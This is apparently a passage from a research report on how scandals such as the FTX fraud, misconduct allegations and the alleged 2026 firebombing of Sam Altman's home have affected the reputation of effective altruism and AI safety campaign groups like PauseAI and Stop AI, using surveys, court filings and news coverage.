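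King dismissed O'Dell in July. He also agreed to stop dealing with Levison directly but stayed in touch through Clarence Jones, another adviser. The FBI found out, and in October Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on King. The FBI never produced proof that Levison was steering King on the party's behalf. King lost a valuable fundraiser and regular contact with a trusted adviser without ending the suspicion. Partial distancing may do more harm than none if someone discovers the remaining contact, although the FBI was already so hostile to King that a clean break might not have satisfied it.

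Like the sponsors and banks during the Hollywood blacklist, the Kennedys were afraid of what others would think of O'Dell, whatever they believed about him themselves. They also had something King needed, which Thurmond did not. That may explain why O'Dell lost his job in the same summer that Rustin kept his. An AI safety group might similarly ignore a hostile senator's demand to drop a colleague but agree to the same request from a friendly senator whose bill it supports.

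Congress passed the Civil Rights Act the following year, but this doesn't show that dismissing O'Dell helped. Kennedy had already committed to the bill, and his assassination and Lyndon Johnson's skill with Congress affected its passage.

People also remember these stories partly because of how they ended. Few people would know Rustin's name if the march had failed. Suppose 100 movements stand by an accused organiser and only 10 of them succeed. If historians write about all 10 successes but only 5 of the 90 failures, a reader will find that loyalty worked in 10 of 15 cases, or 67%, when the true rate was 10%. Famous embarrassments, such as the climate scientists' emails leaked in 2009 or the Heartland Institute's 2012 billboard comparing believers in global warming to the Unabomber, are equally poor guides to the effects of an ordinary scandal.

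### The Humane Society after Wayne Pacelle

Misconduct by a leader resembles the FTX case more closely than a riot or a smear does. Wayne Pacelle had led the Humane Society of the United States, one of the country's largest animal charities, since 2004. In January 2018 newspapers reported that the charity was investigating sexual harassment complaints against him, which he denied. On 1 February the board voted to keep him and end the investigation. Seven directors resigned in protest, some donors said they would stop giving, and Pacelle resigned on 2 February.

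Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors and has roots in effective altruism, withdrew its recommendation of the society's farm animal campaign. Other animal advocates had publicly called for Pacelle to go. He was still accepted in some circles, and he founded a new group, Animal Wellness Action, later that year.

The order of events suggests that donors and colleagues were reacting to the board's decision as well as to the allegations. Donors might forgive an organisation for hiring the wrong person, but a board that ends an inquiry early gives them reason to doubt how it would handle the next complaint. However, only a few days passed between the first reports and the resignation, so it is impossible to separate anger at the board from the still-growing anger over the allegations.

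Threats to stop giving may not lead to lost income either. Large donors can threaten to withdraw their support to force a resignation, then resume it once they get one. People who give $20 a month may never hear of the dispute. Comparing the society's income with that of similar animal charities would help show whether the scandal reduced it, unless the scandal also drove donors away from those charities or sent the society's former donors to them.

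## What the FTX fraud did to the standing of effective altruism

Researchers surveyed opinions of effective altruism (EA) before and after FTX collapsed in November 2022, so estimating the scandal's effect requires less evidence from other movements than it does for most scandals. The surveys cover the general public and EA's own members, but not policymakers. They also measure opinions of EA, not of AI risk advocates in general.

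### Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student when William MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity. He later founded FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, and publicly promoted effective altruism as his wealth grew. In 2022 FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, gave money to AI safety groups, among others. Bankman-Fried's companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

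A jury found Sam Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (AP, 2026). According to the court, Bankman-Fried told customers that their money was safe while he spent it on property, political contributions and investments, and he falsified records to hide the transfers. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. The court also upheld an order for him to forfeit $11 billion (ABI, *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, 2026). He had applied for a presidential pardon days before the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

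Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction establishes that he defrauded people of billions of dollars. The jury did not have to decide whether anyone at an EA charity knew about the fraud or should have guessed, or whether EA's ideas encouraged him, so blaming the movement requires other evidence.

### A fraudster better known than his movement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for a project called Pulse. In the survey, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people who said they understood EA to explain it in their own words, and the answers suggested that only 1–2% of adults really knew of it. By comparison, 16% said they had heard of FTX and 20% of Bankman-Fried, although the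 survey didn't check those claims in the same way.

Polls that don't check whether respondents really know of EA can greatly overstate awareness. After the collapse, YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* compares this with an earlier survey, in which 19% claimed to know of EA but only 2.6% remained after the strictest checks. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports on that survey of 6,130 people, conducted in April 2022, seven months before FTX fell. Although the fraud made Bankman-Fried famous, *Pulse 2024*, which covers the project's first wave, found no reliable increase in awareness of EA since the collapse.

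In 2025, 65–70% of people who knew of EA viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively, depending on how strictly the researchers judged awareness. By the strict standard, those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap was similar by the looser standard (4.5 against 5.5), and neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

That doesn't prove that FTX lowered anyone's opinion. People who have heard of FTX probably follow financial and technology news more closely, so they may have come across other criticisms of EA. They may also have been more suspicious of billionaires' charity from the start. Pulse surveyed each person only once, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion fell.

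A scandal can also change who knows of a movement. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the first wave, suggests that some people may have encountered EA only through FTX. Someone who could describe EA only as Bankman-Fried's philosophy would pass Pulse's strict test of awareness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people knew of EA before the scandal and rated it 5.6 on average. Forty of them later hear about FTX but don't change their minds. Another 20 people learn of EA only because of the fraud, and rate it 2. The average among the 60 people who know of both is now:

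(40 × 5.6 + 20 × 2) ÷ 60 = 4.4

The 60 people who know of EA but not FTX still rate EA 5.6. The resulting gap matches the one in the survey exactly, although nobody's opinion of EA has fallen. The scandal has still done some harm, because it has given 20 people a bad first impression of a movement they might otherwise never have heard of.

The first wave, from 2024, provides some evidence that the FTX fraud hurt the standing of effective altruism (EA). Only 39 people passed the strict test, and about 15 of them (38%) had a negative view of EA. Nine people mentioned FTX when they explained what EA was, and all nine were in this negative group. Without them, about 6 of the remaining 30 people would have been negative, or 20%. With so few people, a handful of different answers would have changed these percentages considerably.

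By 2025, the share of Americans who said they had heard of FTX had also fallen by three percentage points from the first wave. Among people who knew of EA, opinions of it did not reliably change, but the samples were too small to detect a modest recovery.

Pulse also gave a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. The share who liked the idea fell from 64% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while the share who disliked it fell from 9% to 7% and more people were neutral. The drop in positive views was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX is an unlikely cause, since the people given the description didn't know of EA and fewer Americans remembered FTX than the year before. The description mentioned charities working on global poverty, and the 2025 wave began weeks after the Trump administration froze foreign aid. The freeze could have made the idea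 sound more partisan, but the survey did not test this.

Rethink Priorities does not appear to have published a later wave of Pulse, so the survey can't show how opinions changed after US officials attacked EA by name in September 2026. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, published that October, the philosopher Peter Singer cited *The Economist* and wrote that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it (Singer, 2026). That would match Pulse's 2025 results. But Singer helped launch the movement, and he gives no date for the polling, which may predate the attacks.

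### Officials who have heard of both

The public's ignorance of EA limits the damage to its reputation among them. That protection disappears in places where nearly everyone has heard of both EA and FTX. A simple formula shows how much difference this can make:

average shift in opinion = share who know the group × share of those who also know of the scandal × drop in rating among people who know of both

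The figures below are invented, except for two that come loosely from Pulse: the public's awareness of EA, taken as 1.5%, and the 1.2-point gap between people who had heard of FTX and people who hadn't.

| Audience | Know of EA | Of those, know of FTX | Drop in rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 1.5% | 50% | 1.2 points | 0.009 points |
| Policy office | 80% | 90% | 1.2 points | 0.86 points |
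| Policy office, smaller drop | 80% | 90% | 0.4 points | 0.29 points |

No ordinary poll could detect a shift of 0.009 points. The same scandal would lower the average rating in the policy office by nearly a hundred times as much, even though each person who knew of both lowered their rating by the same amount.

The first two rows are based on the assumption that FTX caused the whole gap in the survey. This is probably too pessimistic, especially for officials who know many honest effective altruists. In the last row, the drop is a third as large, but the shift is still about thirty times the public's.

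The formula leaves out people who don't recognise the name "effective altruism" but have come to connect AI safety with a cryptocurrency fraud, perhaps because they heard a politician link the two. It also gives everyone's opinion equal weight, although a bill's fate may depend on one committee chair and two staff members.

Nobody appears to have surveyed policymakers about this, so the 80% and 90% remain guesses. When a reader of *Pulse 2024* suggested surveying people who work in policy and technology, the survey team agreed that the results would be valuable but said such small groups would need separate surveys, which it would run if someone paid for them. Many future officials attend elite American universities, where the team's earlier work suggests that awareness of EA could average more than 10%, several times the national figure.

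### What members thought of their leaders

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 members of the EA community who answered questions in December 2022. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Of the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied than before, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. Two-thirds of those who were less satisfied lowered their rating by one point.

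A half-point change may be larger than it sounds. People who would rate a community 3 out of 10 have usually left it, so most ratings from active members fall within a fairly narrow range.

Memory is a poor guide to earlier feelings, though. A follow-up survey a year later asked people how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Those who had also taken the first survey remembered an average of 6.9, but at the time they had said 7.4. This 0.5-point difference is about as large as the fall the first survey had estimated from memory. They may have misremembered or been thinking of a lower point some weeks later, when more details of the fraud had come out.

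Effective altruism's annual survey was already under way when FTX collapsed, and members who answered after the news were less satisfied than those who answered before it. A drop could have occurred without the scandal, because the most committed members tend to respond early and are usually more satisfied. But satisfaction fell at every level of commitment, so the change in who was answering doesn't explain the whole drop.

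The loss of trust was more striking than the loss of satisfaction. Asked about EA's public figures and leaders, not counting employees of FTX and its sister company Alameda Research, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in them. Members worried much more about organisations and people than about ideas:

| The crisis gave me concerns about … | Members who agreed |
|---|---|
| EA's central organisations | 58% |
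| The community and its norms | 55% |
| Leaders of the central organisations | 48% |
| EA's principles or philosophy | 25% |

Even so, large majorities tended to trust the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. More people thought the community had responded well (47%) than badly (21%). Members who prioritised long-term causes, which include AI risk, were less concerned on every question than those who favoured causes such as global poverty. Perhaps people who worked on AI thought the cause was too urgent to abandon over one donor. They may also have been closer to the leaders under criticism and more willing to excuse them.

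The survey could have overstated the damage if angry members were keener to take part, or understated it if the angriest had already left the movement. Only 1,012 of the 3,567 people who completed the annual survey agreed to answer questions about FTX, and another 300 took a separate survey.

The follow-up survey, which ran from December 2023 to early January 2024, found no full recovery. Its 398 respondents gave an average satisfaction of 6.77, down from 6.99 in the first survey. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had also fallen slightly further. Among respondents, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and only 2.5% had stopped donating. These figures leave out people who had lost interest altogether and were unlikely to answer a survey about EA.

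FTX was only one cause of this discontent. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 22% objected to how the community chose between causes and 16% thought it focused too much on AI and other long-term risks. The movement's focus on AI therefore added to the dissatisfaction, which in turn hurt the cause of AI risk.

Effective altruists disagreed about how serious the damage was. In mid-2023, a compilation of surveys of members, students and the public concluded that the collapse had not changed feelings about EA very much overall. Another compilation that October used a wider range of measures, many of which had clearly worsened after FTX fell. Both could be right, since a movement can lose energy while most people's opinion of it stays the same. The timing makes it hard to say how much of the decline FTX caused. Technology shares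 had dropped sharply during 2022, leaving many donors poorer, and newspapers and magazines reported other kinds of misconduct in the community a few months after the collapse.

### Grants that AI safety groups lost or returned

When FTX collapsed, the Future Fund's team resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy estate then tried to recover some of the grants already paid, to repay FTX's creditors. These losses came from the donor's insolvency and fraud, so they would have occurred even if nobody had thought any less of the recipients.

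The FTX fraud could be expensive for groups that its Future Fund had supported. One was Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, an online forum that is one of the main places where people discuss AI risk. Austin, who runs the charitable funding platform Manifund, says that Lightcone received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund, eventually returned about $1.7 million, and spent perhaps another $600,000 on legal fees. The repayment and legal fees together equal about 55% of the original money.

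Manifund's case was still in court in late 2026. The Future Fund had given it $500,000 for a program that let successful users of the prediction market Manifold choose which charities received donations. Manifund gave away most of the money over about two years and offered to return the rest. Austin estimates that Manifund has about $400,000 it can spend freely, which would not cover the full grant, and he has considered making a large personal donation to settle the case.

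Some recipients felt an obligation even after the legal risk had passed. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* was written by a recipient of $33,000 who had spent most of it on legitimate work and still had about $6,000. Any legal duty to return the money had ended in 2024, but the recipient decided that keeping money that came from theft would be wrong, and that the remainder should go to FTX's victims or another good cause.

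Stigma spillover would show up as other donors refusing to fund groups that had done nothing wrong, but the most visible donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), more than doubled its AI safety spending between 2024 and 2025. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 grants for all long-term and existential risks at nearly $490 million, out of about $840 million in total. Global health and development received around $150 million. The article complains that a small community passes this money around among its own members, which suggests that donors had not abandoned the movement.

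But Coefficient Giving is only one funder, and foundations that were new to AI safety might have entered the field after 2022 if FTX had not made it look risky. Without the fraud, the field might also have had a second large donor alongside Coefficient Giving. Manifund's case doesn't help settle the question, because Manifund had received little from major foundations before then.

Organisations were still losing allies over the scandal four years later. In 2026 Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research and a central figure in the fraud. The Centre for Effective Altruism objected publicly, and Austin acknowledged that Manifund had lost the Centre's trust. He also worried that many people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it repaid the whole FTX grant. Unlike Lightcone, which took its grants before the fraud came to light, Manifund knew what Ellison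 had done when it hired her.

Austin pointed out that Manifund moves about $10 million a year, while EA as a whole moves at least $1 billion, and that Manifund's decision did not represent the whole movement. Jacobin nevertheless put a photograph of Ellison at the top of its article about EA's overall finances. Readers who know little about EA could easily see her as typical of it, and blame tends to spread further when the culprit seems typical.

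### Sexual misconduct reports and Jeffrey Epstein's gifts

In February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed, *Time* published accounts from several women who said that men in the EA community had sexually harassed or assaulted them. In March, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported similar allegations from overlapping circles in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people work on AI safety. Many of the accounts were anonymous, and few of the allegations went before a court.

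The harassment reports seem to have contributed less than FTX to members' dissatisfaction. In the follow-up survey, 3% of those who gave reasons named a harassment scandal as very important. However, 19% mentioned wider concerns about diversity and fairness, including sexism, and the reports may have contributed to some of these concerns. The organisers publicised the survey alongside another one on harassment, which may have attracted people who were unusually concerned about it. The survey results don't show how the reports affected EA's reputation outside the community, or how many women decided not to join.

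The financier Jeffrey Epstein also gave money to AI research. An investigation commissioned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in January 2020 that he had given the university $850,000 between 2002 and 2017. The first gift, of $100,000, supported the work of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Another $525,000 went to the MIT Media Lab, which works on many kinds of technology. These gifts paid for research and had no evident connection with campaigns about the dangers of AI. A person's name in Epstein's correspondence or contact lists is not evidence that they took his money or did anything wrong.

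MIT's position is harder to defend than that of most FTX grantees because all but the first of Epstein's gifts came after his 2008 conviction for soliciting prostitution from a minor, which was public knowledge. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, resigned in September 2019 after reports that the lab had tried to conceal its dealings with Epstein. Bankman-Fried had no criminal conviction when people accepted Future Fund grants in early 2022, so a critic has to argue that the grantees should have noticed something about him that his customers, investors and lenders had missed.

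## Violence by people who feared AI, and its effect on campaign groups

The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home in April 2026 allegedly acted out of fear of AI, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud was not an attempt to stop AI. Within days of the firebombing, reporters were asking two campaign groups about their connection with the accused man. The evidence on this case concerns AI directly, but it consists mainly of court papers, news reports and the groups' own statements, which show who was blamed much more clearly than whether the public agreed.

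### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a driveway gate. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. These allegations come from the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), in which an FBI agent gave only the evidence needed to justify an arrest.

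Police also found a document that Moreno-Gama had apparently written. In it he allegedly said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he must "lead by example" if he was going to encourage others to kill. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". If he wrote it, fear of AI was at least his stated motive.

Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He also faces federal charges. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August. His lawyer said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's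 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had ruled on his guilt by then.

It is also not certain that he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf about a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator. Such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

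Two days after the firebombing, there was gunfire at Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities had connected only the firebombing with hatred of AI. The motive for the shooting was unclear at the time, so it shouldn't count as a second attack by someone who feared AI.

### The suspect's contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Some online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives a different account. He joined the group's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. He had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. Moderators found no explicit call to violence in his messages, but warned him about one they considered ambiguous.

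The suspect in the Sam Altman attack used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone about to write to their member of Congress could have posted the same message, although it looks ominous now.

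He had even less contact with Stop AI. The group says he introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Both groups have an interest in playing down the connection. PauseAI admits that one of its moderators began deleting the suspect's messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Still, the FBI agent's complaint doesn't mention either group, and nobody has produced evidence that the suspect did more in them than post messages.

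### Lawful protest and civil disobedience

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in protests, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024.

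| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A halt until AI is safe and under democratic control | A permanent ban |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Accepted if nonviolent |
| Usual methods | Authorised protests, petitions, lobbying | Blockades and other protests at AI companies |
| Suspect's known contact | 34 messages over about two years | An introduction and a question about violence |

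PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Organisers check protest signs for anything that might suggest violence, such as images of blood, and assign someone to keep the pavement clear.

In Stop AI's best-documented action, on 22 February 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police offered to let the protesters continue a few feet away on the public pavement, but the protesters refused. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours. Her lawyer said the judge threw out one of the four, interfering with a business, because of free speech concerns.

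Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and Stuart Russell testified on her behalf. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that about 20 protesters gathered outside City Hall to hear the news, and that the group now plans to concentrate its efforts there. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025, a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

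### The alarm over a Stop AI founder

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. A caller had told police that a man was threatening to harm people near the company's offices, WIRED reported. The man was Sam Kirchner. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat, but the company advised them to hide their badges and avoid clothing with its logo when they left.

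Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money. He had also allegedly renounced nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and attack AI company employees. The group expelled him and warned the police and the companies. Kirchner then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman. No court has ruled on these allegations, and there is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

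Stop AI probably did the right thing by going to the police, but its public statement ended with a message to Kirchner that included "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this was highly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had been afraid that he might hurt them. PauseAI US had to explain that Stop AI was "a completely separate organization". It acknowledged holding one protest with Kirchner, in February 2024, before Stop AI existed.

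### The killings linked to the Zizians

Police and reporters have linked six deaths in three states to a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after the nickname of Jack LaSota, whose online writing attracted its members. One member died during an attack on a California landlord in 2022, and the landlord was killed in early 2025. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were killed in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, border agent David Maland and group member Felix Bauckholt died in a shootout in Vermont.

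Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of murdering Maland and are seeking the death penalty. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have also charged another member with killing the landlord, and Zajko with supplying weapons to Youngblut. LaSota faces weapons and drug charges and a federal charge of being an armed fugitive, according to GBH (2025). WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail awaiting trial a year after Maland's death. One of them, Daniel Blank, was granted bail that February, set at $15,000 according to Fortune (2026).

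LaSota came out of the rationalist community, a loose network of people interested in clearer reasoning, many of whom read the forum LessWrong and worry about AI. By 2019 LaSota had turned against the community and joined a protest outside a retreat run by one of its organisations. The community's connection is therefore real, but it is with hostile former associates.

News reports often described the group's beliefs in only a phrase. WBUR's *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges* (2025) called the group "cultlike" and its members "radical computer scientists focused on veganism, gender identity and artificial intelligence". Court TV's *Zizian group member pleads not guilty to murder of Vermont border agent* described young, highly intelligent computer scientists with anarchist beliefs. Neither phrase mentions rationalists, and someone who read only the first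 would learn that the group cared about AI but not that the group feared it.

A landlord, a member's parents and a border agent are unlikely targets for anyone trying to stop AI. Even if juries convict every defendant, these killings would be crimes by people who once shared social circles with some AI risk advocates, not clearly violence on behalf of the cause. In that respect, they resemble the FTX fraud more than the attack on Altman's home.

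### Whether alarming warnings lead to violence

After the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, criticised "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI without singling out one side, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of the campaign groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for purpose, even if nobody explicitly calls for violence.

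The document found on Moreno-Gama gives this argument some support, because in it he allegedly described the same danger that advocates warn about and gave it as a reason to kill. The argument can hold even if almost everyone who hears such warnings remains peaceful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warnings reach 50 million people and raise each person's chance of attempting a murder by one in 50 million. The expected result is one extra attempt.

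It is much harder to say whose warnings were responsible. AI executives have been issuing them for years. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes Elon Musk saying in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei writing in January 2026 that "humanity needs to wake up". Altman himself has said that AI could have extreme outcomes. The criminal complaint doesn't record what Moreno-Gama had read. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, the causes are even harder to separate, because illness may have led him to violence while the warnings gave him a target.

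People also attack AI-related targets for reasons unrelated to extinction. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France, and justified the attack by accusing the operator of complicity in surveillance and genocide, according to ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the Altman attack as part of a quiet escalation over several years. Some of this violence would probably continue even if advocates stopped talking about extinction, though their warnings may still have contributed to the Altman attack.

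Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He told the Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He concluded that preventing radicalisation has to be a continuing effort.

### Whether peaceful groups prevent lone attacks

PauseAI told its critics that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns. He thought it would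 be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

The two best-known cases don't fit this claim very well. Months before he allegedly attacked Altman's home, Moreno-Gama had found both groups, and both had discouraged violent talk. Kirchner had co-founded a nonviolent organisation and had all the community and purpose it could offer, yet he allegedly gave up on nonviolence.

PauseAI could answer that Moreno-Gama never came to an event, so he was the kind of isolated person it worries about. But this makes the claim almost impossible to disprove, because any future attacker will also be someone the peaceful groups failed to reach or persuade. Nobody can count the people who might have become violent but went to a march instead, so the claim is also hard to confirm.

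The Kirchner case supports the more modest claim that organised groups can at least report a member who becomes dangerous, whether or not they make members less likely to become dangerous. His colleagues noticed that he had changed, then cut off his access to money and warned his possible targets. A man brooding alone at home would have had no colleagues to do this.

Attacks are too rare to study, but researchers could still test the claim by measuring attitudes to violence. A campaign group with more applicants than it can handle could randomly choose which ones to invite to local meetings immediately and which to invite three months later. An anonymous survey of both groups, taken just before the second starts attending, would show whether the meetings had made people more or less willing to excuse violence. The survey would miss people like Moreno-Gama, who apparently never applied.

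### Whether people could tell the groups apart

In the climate experiments, some moderate groups gained support after people read about a more extreme group. For PauseAI to gain in this way, the public would have to see the attacker as an outsider and a contrast to the group, but several things made that difficult.

PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse because their names are so similar. Goldman introduced them as "two anti-AI groups with similar names" and covered them in the same article. To someone who has heard of neither, "pause" and "stop" mean nearly the same thing, and there is no hint in the names that one group forbids illegal protest while the other practises it. Their shared past could also make them harder to tell apart, as Dasch and colleagues suspected it had in their American experiment.

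PauseAI was the more moderate group, but it had more to explain than Stop AI after the attack because the suspect had posted far more often on PauseAI's server. A reader who knew only about the posts might reasonably have thought PauseAI was the more extreme of the two.

A lone attacker also has no organisation of his own, so journalists and commentators have to decide how to categorise him. Fortune ran Lozano and Oyekanmi's Associated Press report, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), under a headline that called the accused man "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Krishnan also used "doomer" for the people he accused of inciting the attack. A label that puts an alleged attacker, a campaigner with a permit and a computer scientist at Berkeley in one category makes assimilation more likely. Lubrano warned that it is easy to confuse groups that raise awareness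 of AI's dangers with violent ones.

Contrast also requires people to disapprove of the attack, and not everyone did. Fortune (2026) found comments on Instagram and TikTok such as "FREE THAT MAN HE DID NOTHING WRONG". People who comment on news stories are not a representative sample of the public, so these comments are weak evidence of how common the view is. But a group that condemns the attacker may look timid to people who admire him.

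Elmore expects the confusion to fade as people learn more about AI, and says it will not be "so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush". She may be right about people who follow the subject, but others may hear of these groups only when something goes wrong.

PauseAI and Stop AI's quick condemnations could have limited the damage. PRRI's *Americans Point to Political Leaders' Failing to Condemn Their Followers' Violent Rhetoric* (2026), a national survey about politics in general, found that 67% of Americans said leaders' failure to condemn violent rhetoric by their followers contributes a lot to violence. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

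### The missing evidence on public opinion

No published poll or experiment appears to have measured what people think of PauseAI or Stop AI since the attack. Polls on AI itself don't measure opinion of these groups, so the remaining evidence is anecdotal. Sizemore said some Stop AI members were anxious about becoming too closely associated with the attack. Elmore, who was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, ended up answering questions about a man she had never worked with.

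A survey experiment could measure the effect fairly cheaply. Researchers would assign people at random to read one of four news reports:

- an unrelated crime
- the attack on Altman's home, with no mention of any group
- the attack, with the fact that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's server
- the same report as the third, plus two sentences on how PauseAI differs from Stop AI

Everyone would then read the same short descriptions of both groups and rate the groups, AI safety researchers in general, and a well-known scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton. Comparing the first two versions would show whether the attack hurts groups that aren't named in the report. The third would show how much the 34 chat messages lower PauseAI's ratings, and the fourth would show whether explaining the difference helps. Researchers should vary the order of the ratings, because the order changed the result in the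 Barschel experiment.

The study would need about 800 people for each version, or 3,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions as small as the gain Simpson and colleagues found for moderates. Researchers should also question the same people again a month later, since an effect that lasts ten minutes would not matter much to a campaign.

The groups' records would show whether the real attack had consequences. PauseAI could publish its weekly numbers of new volunteers, donations and meetings with legislators from late 2025 to late 2026. Local campaigns against data centres could serve as a comparison group, because they draw on some of the same public anger but had no link with Moreno-Gama. The comparison would be imperfect, because the shooting in Indianapolis may have hurt those campaigns. A similar fall in both sets of figures would therefore not prove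 that the Altman attack did PauseAI no harm.

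## How opponents of AI regulation use the movement's associations

A White House adviser blamed "the doomers" after the attack on Sam Altman's home, but critics had been tying AI safety proposals to disreputable people since 2023. They usually name a network, such as EA, connect a proposal to it through a grant, a job or a friendship, and then mention the most notorious person in the network, who is nearly always Sam Bankman-Fried. The evidence on this tactic concerns AI directly, but it consists of what critics said and what officials did next, which isn't enough to show that the tactic changed policy.

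### The congressional fellows and the OpenAI board

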